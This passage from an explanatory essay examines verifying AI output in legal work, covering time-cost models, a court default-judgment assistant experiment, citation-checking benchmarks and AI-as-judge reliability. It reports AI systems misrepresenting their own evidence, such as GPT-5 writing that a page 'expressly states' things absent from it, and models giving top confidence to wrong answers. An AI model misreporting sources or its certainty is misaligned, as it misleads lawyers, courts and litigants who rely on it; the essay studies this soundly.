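The article also objects that Yuvaraj blames AI for the faults of general-purpose chatbots, which it says no lawyer should use for research. A reader replied in the comments that many lawyers do use them, and that specialist tools haven't eliminated the problem. A court decision from April 2026 supports the second point, though one case can't show how common the problem is. *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (LLRX, 2026) reports that in *U.S. v. Farris*, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel.

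The article also says that humans make mistakes and that the technology is improving quickly. Both are true, and Yuvaraj's reliance on older error rates is a weakness. But a better tool reduces the need for checking only once users have good evidence that it is better. The same commenter points out that users also have to look for what the AI left out, which the article does not address.

### When does checking cancel the saving?

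Lijo's paper has a simple model that helps to separate the cases. Suppose that a share *q* of AI answers contains a mistake, that finding one takes *κ* minutes on average if it is there, that fixing it takes *R* minutes, and that missing it eventually costs somebody *c* minutes. A person who wants to minimize the total time, including the cost of missed mistakes, should check for this long:

- checking time = κ × ln(q × (c − R) / κ)

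If the result is negative, checking isn't worth it. The table applies the formula to a tool that is wrong 20% of the time, with ten minutes to fix each mistake. The 20% is an assumption, near the low end of the rates Magesh and colleagues found for legal tools in 2024. The figures in brackets are the share of answers still wrong after the check.

| Average time to find a mistake | A missed mistake costs 10 hours | A missed mistake costs 100 hours |
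|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 16 minutes (0.85%) | 27 minutes (0.08%) |
| 1 hour | 41 minutes (10%) | 3 hours (1%) |

When mistakes are easy to find, making a mistake ten times as costly adds only about 12 minutes of checking, so Yuvaraj's "correspondingly greater" doesn't hold. A mistake in STARA's answer on West Virginia would be easy to find, because the answer cites one section, and reading one sentence of that section is enough to tell whether the citation supports the answer.

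The paradox is much more plausible when mistakes are hard to find, because three hours of checking could easily exceed the time the tool saved. Even the 41 minutes of checking in the bottom row wouldn't be worthwhile for a lawyer, because one answer in ten would still be wrong. The model's assumptions make that error rate acceptable at the lower stakes, but a court probably wouldn't accept it.

Much statutory research also belongs in the bottom row, because the text that makes an answer wrong may be outside the cited section, as it was for the Arden claimant. Finding a missing regulation or court decision could take as long as the original research. The model doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a reader who keeps looking at a draft will eventually find the mistake.

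Stakes alone don't decide whether AI saves time. A practitioner's article in Law Journal Newsletters (2026) describes checking as a light burden for low-stakes tasks and a heavy one for core legal work. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a high-stakes answer with one precise quotation can be quicker to check than a low-stakes answer with a dozen imprecise citations.

Doing the quickest checks first also saves time. If a cited section doesn't exist or belongs to another state, the reader can discard the citation in seconds without looking for exceptions to it. The reader can then limit the slow search for missing law to answers that pass these checks.

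In Lijo's model, as long as checking is worthwhile, a more accurate tool shortens the work but doesn't reduce the number of mistakes that get through, because people respond by checking less. Making mistakes easier to find reduces missed mistakes and total cost. If the model is right, vendors would help careful users more by providing exact quotations than by raising accuracy another point or two.

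### What cited quotations did for court reviewers

The default judgment experiment by Worledge and colleagues is the best evidence that people can check answers and still work quickly. A court can enter a default judgment when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review as many as 30,000 requests a year for such judgments in debt collection cases. They have about four minutes per case to check that the request meets more than a dozen legal requirements.

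Four minutes of checking isn't enough. An audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment found that 4% had a major defect that should have prevented any judgment. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and in 32%, the creditor should have had to correct its papers first. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had a defect serious enough for rejection, but the court hadn't rejected any of them for failing the requirements that the audit covered.

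Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model since replaced. For each requirement, the assistant finds relevant passages in the case file, and the software confirms that each quotation appears there. Only after this check does the model write a recommendation, with links to the quotations. This order prevents the model from inventing a quotation to fit a conclusion.

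Sixty-six law students took 80 minutes of training and then reviewed twelve cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. About half had the assistant. On the average requirement, those who had it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't (a relative gain of 6.0%) and 12.8 seconds faster (25.9%).

The gains differed a lot between requirements:

| Requirement | Fewer errors | Less time |
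|---|---|---|
| The evidence supports the balance at the time the lender wrote off the debt | 62% | 30% |
| The evidence supports the debtor's last known address | 48% | 31% |
| The evidence supports the last payment date, and the claim isn't too old | 47% | 34% |
| The request doesn't ask for more than the complaint did | 5% (could be chance) | 24% |

The first three require searching many pages for one fact, while the last requires comparing two documents that the reviewer can find at once. The researchers suggest that AI helps most when a person can verify an answer faster than they could find it themselves. They cite an earlier experiment with 206 law students that fits this explanation. AI highlighting of passages in legal complaints cut the students' time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

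Students who reviewed the assistant's recommendations scored one to three points higher than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements and two points lower on the other, though chance could explain these differences. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on cases that students without the assistant had judged correctly.

If court staff saved the same 25.9% of the four minutes they spend on each case, 30,000 cases would take about 500 fewer hours a year. This estimate is rough because experienced staff may gain less than students who are new to the work. The court might do better to spend the saved time on the cases it now gets wrong.

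The result doesn't transfer directly to legal research. The reviewers had a closed file and a fixed list of requirements, so they never had to ask whether another law applied. The experiment tested the support check under good conditions but didn't test the governing-law check.

### Do law students notice wrong answers?

For *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students about how often they check AI output. They didn't test whether the students could spot mistakes in it, so the survey doesn't answer the question in the paper's subtitle, which is whether students know when legal AI is wrong.

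About 53% of the students said they check only "sometimes". Students who had come across fake citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for students who had never seen one. The researchers suggest that bad experiences make students more careful, but it is at least as plausible that students who check more often find more fakes.

Knowing the penalty doesn't seem enough to make checking routine. Nearly 82% knew that submitting invented cases to an Indian court can lead to contempt proceedings, but 71% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

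The same paper tested three AI products on 60 contract law problems in early 2026 and asked each to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI got 19 problems wrong and rated its confidence at 9 or 10 on all of them. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, got seven wrong and rated its confidence at 9 or 10 on four. A user who saved time by checking only answers rated below 9 would therefore have caught none of Meta AI's mistakes.

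Some of these mistakes would have taken very little time to catch. For example, Perplexity, an AI search product, gave a made-up seven-day period for fixing a breach of contract, but section 20 of India's Specific Relief Act requires 30 days' written notice. Anyone who opened section 20 would probably have seen the problem within a minute.

### Who pays when nobody checks?

Skipping the check saves time for the person who skips it. Lijo imagines two analysts who use AI to write the same short brief, which takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against its sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other accepts the draft without checking it and finishes in six. The second analyst appears to have saved 28 minutes more, but someone else will have to deal with the two wrong figures.

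Overconfidence makes this worse. In one example from Lijo's model, a user believes a tool makes a tenth of the mistakes it really makes. Finding a mistake takes five minutes on average, and missing one loses ten hours. The user saves about 12 minutes of work per task, but the extra missed mistakes leave everyone together 33.5 minutes worse off.

In litigation, the opposing lawyer and the judge often do the checking that the filing lawyer skipped, and either side's client may pay for it. A public database now lists more than 2,293 incidents of AI-invented material in court cases, according to Williams. Sanctions shift some of that cost back to the filing lawyer, but only after someone else has found the mistake.

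People without lawyers usually have to check AI answers themselves. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied 153 accounts that people posted on Reddit about using AI for their own legal problems. About 17% described checking the advice independently, and in 19.6% of the discussions the user asked other Reddit members to assess it before acting. Most mentioned neither. Some of those people may have checked without saying so, and people who post about AI on Reddit aren't typical of AI users in general.

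Even the 17% overstates how many people read the law, because it includes 15 accounts of users who compared answers from several AI models. Comparing answers may reveal a disagreement, but two models can give the same expired rule.

A duty to verify can fall hardest on the people least able to meet it. Where a judge has adopted New York's model rule on AI, it binds both lawyers and people who represent themselves, and either can face sanctions. Williams also notes that a New York bar report tells legal aid organizations to measure their own tools' error rates, although they have little money or staff for it. Low-income Americans get too little or no help with 92% of their civil legal problems, and many of them are therefore choosing between an unchecked AI answer and no answer.

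The direction of a mistake affects whether anyone discovers it. If an unemployed person reads in an AI-generated answer that she qualifies for benefits when she doesn't, the agency will probably correct her when she applies, or ask for the money back later. If she reads that she doesn't qualify when she does, she may never apply, and nobody will have any reason to check the answer.

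## Can software do part of the checking?

Reviewers spend most of their checking time reading, so software would save the most time by doing some of the reading. A program with access to the source text can confirm that a citation exists and that a quotation is accurate. Language models can also assess whether a source supports a claim, but they accept too many unsupported claims to make the final decision. Finding law that an answer left out is still mostly a job for people, though software can help them search.

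| Check | What software can do | What is left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Look up the citation in a database | Decide what "not found" means |
| Quotation | Search the source for the quoted words | Decide whether a small change matters |
| Support | Compare the claim with the source, using a language model | Read the claims that the model rejects and a sample of those it accepts |
| Completeness | Collect definitions, cross-references and later changes | Decide what else might govern the question |

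### What a program can look up

Software needs a database to check whether a cited source exists, because language models are bad at recalling citations. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, 2026) tested 21 models without access to a database. The best model scored below 7 out of 100 at retrieving or completing case citations. On these tasks, 20 of the 21 models gave misleading answers, such as a specific but wrong case, more than 94% of the time.

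For quotations, an ordinary text search can do better than a language model. Verma gave models a passage from a court document and the page it cited, and asked whether the page supported the passage. In one example, the passage quoted a rule that "statements must be analyzed in context", but the page was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation anyway. When it wrongly accepted a citation that came with a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time, so a text search would have caught nearly all of these errors. (The search has to allow for brackets and ellipses, which lawyers use to mark changes to a quotation.)

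### The Princeton citation benchmark

The most detailed test of automated citation checking is *Who Checks the Citations?*, published by three Princeton researchers in June 2026. They collected 1,300 short excerpts. A thousand came from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and the researchers inserted errors into half of these. The other 300 were written by language models to state what a case had decided, and the researchers checked them against Westlaw. The excerpts contain 4,499 citations, and 1,107 of these have an error.

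The errors are of five kinds, modeled on mistakes in real court filings. This table gives an example of each, with the share that two systems found:

| Error | Example | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | A volume of a law report that was never published | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched case name | *Boone v. Vinson*, with the volume and page of *Cinel v. Connick* | 100% | 83.8% |
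| Wrong page | Page 511 instead of 514 | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | "exclusions" instead of "carveouts" | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | A ruling about "these rules" becomes one about "any private policies" | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The researchers built the non-existent citations from names of law reports that don't exist, which made the perfect score on them easier to achieve. A false citation to a plausible volume of a real series would be harder to rule out.

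The researchers tested five models as agents, meaning that each model chose its own next step. The agent first listed every citation, quotation and claim in the excerpt and marked them as pending. It then chose one of eight actions, such as looking up a citation in CourtListener (a free database of court decisions), searching inside a decision or searching the web. It updated the list after each action and stopped within 30 steps. The researchers also ran Claude Code, a commercial agent from Anthropic, with its own software and similar search tools.

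| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no search | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 agent | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B agent | 28.9% | 65.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B agent | 21.1% | 55.1% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash agent | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-8B agent | 12.0% | 41.1% | 18.6% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either of them is low. The paper's abstract gives only recall and F1 for GPT-5, but a reader can work out the precision from those two:

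- precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1)
- GPT-5: 0.55 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.55) ≈ 0.41

About 59% of GPT-5's flags were false alarms. The recall figures by type imply that the 390 excerpts in the test set contained 314 errors. GPT-5 found 265 of them and raised about 385 false alarms, or roughly one per excerpt. Claude Code found about 197 and raised about 62 false alarms.

Claude Code has the higher F1, but F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which suits few users. A lawyer who faces sanctions for a single false citation might prefer GPT-5 because she would miss 49 errors instead of 117, though she would have to review about 650 flags instead of 260.

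False alarms would also be a bigger problem in practice, because about a quarter of the citations in the benchmark have an error and a careful lawyer's brief has far fewer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations are wrong and the systems perform as they did in the test. GPT-5 would find 42 errors among nearly 400 flags, so its precision would fall to about 11%, while Claude Code's would be about 35%. These estimates are rough, since the systems could flag several parts of the same citation.

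Some apparent false alarms were real errors by the lawyers who wrote the briefs. One brief misspelled the company name DDR as "DRR". Another quoted "so theoretical and broad" where the source had "so abstract and sweeping". The researchers corrected their answer key when they found these mistakes, much as Afane and colleagues reread the statutes behind STARA's apparent errors.

### Paywalls and step limits

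No free database in the United States has every court decision. CourtListener, one such database, lacked about 10% of the citations in the briefs that the Princeton researchers collected. The test set included 132 genuine citations that were missing from CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, apparently because it treated a missing entry as proof that the case didn't exist. GPT-5 flagged 25% and confirmed 40 of the others through other sources, such as court dockets.

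Page numbers are even harder to check, because the official ones come from commercial publishers' layouts and many are available only on Westlaw or LexisNexis. About a fifth of the decisions the agents opened had no usable text or no page numbers, which helps explain why even GPT-5 found only about half of the wrong pages. People without a subscription, including those who represent themselves in court, have the same trouble. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, so a tribunal there could tell a litigant that checking a case takes "a simple search on CanLII".

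GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, although the median excerpt had only two citations. It reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of excerpts, and reaching the limit accounted for about 37% of the errors it missed. In 39.7% of excerpts, it wasted steps by looking up the same citation more than once. A full brief would take much longer. The longest one the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations.

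### What carries over to statutes

The Princeton benchmark covers only court decisions, and Verma also left out statutes and regulations. Some of the work should be easier with statutes, because state legislatures publish their codes online and a section number is the same in every edition. This mostly removes the problems with paywalls and page numbers.

Dates are a bigger problem for statutes and regulations than for court decisions, because a decision keeps its wording while the text of a section can change from one year to the next. Finding a quotation in today's code shows only that the words are there today, so a program checking an answer about an earlier claim needs a copy of the code from that date. Michigan's expired benefit formula can cause the opposite mistake. It is still in the code, so an answer that applied it to a current claim would pass both the existence check and the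 quotation check. A program could at least highlight phrases such as "before October 1, 2000" for the reader.

Software can also follow cross-references in both directions. In the invented Arden code, a search for "310(b)" would find § 388, which ended the exemption and mentions § 310(b), even though § 310(b) doesn't mention § 388. A search for "part-time work" in quotation marks would find the definition in § 301. These searches need no legal judgment, and they would have given the claimant's lawyer both provisions that made the answer wrong. They wouldn't find a court decision that struck down § 388, or a regulation that used different words.

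### Does the source support the claim?

Checking whether a source supports a claim requires judgment, so software has to use a language model for it. *When Citations Mislead?* tests this task under good conditions. Two researchers at the University at Albany used a language model to write 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court. They gave seven models the full text of the decision with each claim and asked them to label the claim as supported, contradicted or not found in the text.

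The best model, a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time. The researchers had also used it to collect their example claims, which may have helped it. Overall, the seven models accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, and 15.4% of the claims that the text didn't address. To reject an unaddressed claim, a model has to detect that something is absent from a long document.

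Some of these mistakes happened because the models used legal knowledge from outside the decision they had been given. One claim described a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", but the decision mentioned only the number of the statute that creates this offense. Most of the models accepted the claim. They were probably right about the statute, and a lawyer might forgive the mistake because the claim is true. But a model that fills gaps from memory will also do so when its memory is out of date.

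Verma's test is harder because it changes only the page number, so the model reads the wrong page of the right case. Across 14 configurations, models caught 93% to 100% of citations to a completely unrelated case, but only 37% to 61% of wrong pages in court opinions. GPT-5.4, released in 2026, still missed 40% of the wrong pages with extended reasoning. The models tended to accept a page because it was about the right subject.

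More demanding instructions helped, at a price. Verma told the models to confirm that any quoted words appear on the page, and not to accept a page merely because its topic fits:

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Good citations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% → 73.2% | 13.1% → 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% → 77.9% | 11.9% → 36.4% |

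Reading the model's explanation can't replace reading the page. For about two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted, GPT-5 wrote in its explanation that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that wasn't there.

### How AI judges work

Researchers also use language models to grade whole answers, a method called "LLM-as-a-judge". *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviewed this work for law and found three main ways to instruct the judge. The judge can compare the answer with an expert's reference answer, score it on general qualities such as clarity and correctness, or check it against a rubric, which is a list of requirements that an expert wrote for that question.

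Scoring answers on general qualities alone works badly. In one test that Nagl reviews, such scores had a correlation of only 0.02 to 0.08 with those of legal experts. Giving the model material written for the question usually helps. When researchers gave GPT-5 the sample solution and grading scheme for German public law exams, its agreement with the human grader rose from 0.58 to 0.91, measured by weighted kappa. But the same additions lowered agreement for GPT-5.1, so a team needs to test its own combination of model and instructions.

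To check an AI judge, the team has lawyers grade a sample of the same answers. Drozdov and colleagues, whose legal research test uses rubrics, had three attorneys and three AI judges mark 341 requirements as met or unmet. GPT-5.4 matched the attorneys' majority verdict on 87.4% of them (kappa 0.72), while the attorneys matched each other on 83.4% (kappa 0.64). A majority vote removes some individual slips, so it is easier to agree with than a single person, and the higher figure doesn't show that the model grades better than an attorney. Nagl also objects that the two figures aren't directly comparable.

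The kind of mistake also matters. GPT-5.4 wrongly passed 5.6% of all the requirements, which sounds low, but the attorneys had failed only 32.3% of them:

- GPT-5.4: 5.6 / 32.3 ≈ 17% of unmet requirements passed
- Gemini 3.1 Pro: 2.9 / 32.3 ≈ 9% of unmet requirements passed

Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 because its wrong passes and wrong failures nearly cancel out, which keeps the average score about right. That makes it a sensible choice for ranking models. Gemini is better for catching mistakes because it wrongly passes about half as many requirements as GPT-5.4, though it wrongly fails more.

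### When high agreement means little

Because most answers from a good tool are correct, agreement is hard to interpret. Suppose that a lawyer and an AI judge each mark 97 of 100 answers as correct, but none of the three answers the lawyer rejects are among the three the judge rejects. They agree on 94 answers, but kappa is about −0.03, close to the zero for the two readers who agreed on 48 of 50 states.

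Gwet's AC1 estimates luck differently. It assumes that reviewers rarely guess when nearly every item gets the same label, so it subtracts much less:

- kappa: chance agreement = 0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.942
- AC1: chance agreement = 2 × 0.97 × 0.03 ≈ 0.058, so AC1 = (0.94 − 0.058) / (1 − 0.058) ≈ 0.94

Gwet's AC2 extends the same idea to rating scales. The analyst chooses how much credit to give ratings that are close but not identical, and this choice can change the result a lot. The AC2 of 0.78 that Pradhan and colleagues found for GPT-4o falls to 0.63 with another standard weighting.

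In the example above, AC1 was 0.94 even though the judge caught none of the three answers that the lawyer rejected. Kappa can understate agreement, but it gives a more accurate picture than AC1 if the purpose is to find wrong answers. The share of the lawyer's rejected answers that the judge also rejected, here 0 of 3, is simpler and more useful than either measure.

Verma's check on human reviewers shows the same problem with real data. Three legal analysts labeled ten citations from briefs and all agreed on eight of them. A version of kappa for three people was −0.07, and AC1 was 0.85. These figures are possible only if the majority chose the same label for all ten citations, so the sample can't show whether the analysts would agree on the other label, with either measure. A better sample would include enough wrong answers to measure agreement on them separately.

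### Will the judge make the same mistakes?

An AI judge may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer. If both learned an outdated rule from similar training data, the judge will approve an answer that relies on it. Nagl cites research in which AI judges without a reference answer agreed with experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves.

Drozdov and colleagues concluded that AI judges did not favor models from their own company, because each judge agreed least with the attorneys on those models. That is weak evidence, since the disagreement could come from a judge being too lenient rather than too harsh.

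The Albany results suggest that different models share some mistakes. Of the 3,396 claims, 290 were misjudged by three or more of the seven models. Their accuracy rates imply that this number would have been about 50 if their errors had been unrelated. But only eight claims were misjudged by all seven, so a second model from another company will still catch many of the first one's errors.

Software can misgrade legal answers even when it has a reference answer. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers had three models write judgments for a Polish exam that qualifies people to decide public procurement appeals. GPT-4o, given the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis, scored the judgments between 85 and 90 out of 100. According to Nagl, the official committee had failed all three, giving them 8 to 37 points.

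AI judges also tend to follow the majority view where the law is open to interpretation. Nagl reviews a study of Thai bar exam answers in which three examiners disagreed on a point that the grading rules didn't cover. Of 26 AI judges, 22 scored in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the minority's defensible reading. A team that wants to label some answers "contested" therefore can't rely on AI judges to find them.

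### Sorting answers for human review

These are good reasons not to let an AI judge decide alone, but it can still choose which answers people read first. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of questions about statutes, gives figures that show how well this can work. An AI judge and human raters marked GPT-4o's answers against official ones:

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
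| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge rejected more answers than the people did, which is the better way to err when a person reads everything it rejects. A reviewer who read only the rejected answers would skip 62% of the reading and still see about 97% of the wrong answers. More than a quarter of the rejected answers would be fine.

That result depends on having official answers to compare with, so it applies to a team scoring a tool against an answer key but not to a lawyer with a new question. Like any review that starts from a key, the method also passes every answer where the tool and the key are both wrong.

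When there is no reference answer, software can sort answers by whether the retrieved sources support them. *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems* (Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this at Thomson Reuters. If an answer failed the check, the system could send it to a person or write a new one. The best method split the answer and its sources into claims and compared them. It took 26 seconds per answer and had an F1 of 0.77 on the test set, averaged over supported and unsupported answers. Asking GPT-4o directly took 2 seconds and scored 0.76. The vendor ran the test itself, with models that have since been replaced. GPT-4o had also written the faulty answers by making small changes to good ones, so real mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

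Whichever method a team uses, people should still read a random sample of the answers that the judge passes, to find out how many bad ones it lets through. The sample has to come from the tool under review, because a judge that does well on human-written answers may do worse on AI-generated ones. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal case solutions, GPT-5.4 mini passed a statistical test of whether it could replace a human reviewer on solutions written by people. It failed the same test on solutions written by language models, though the group of reviewers was small.
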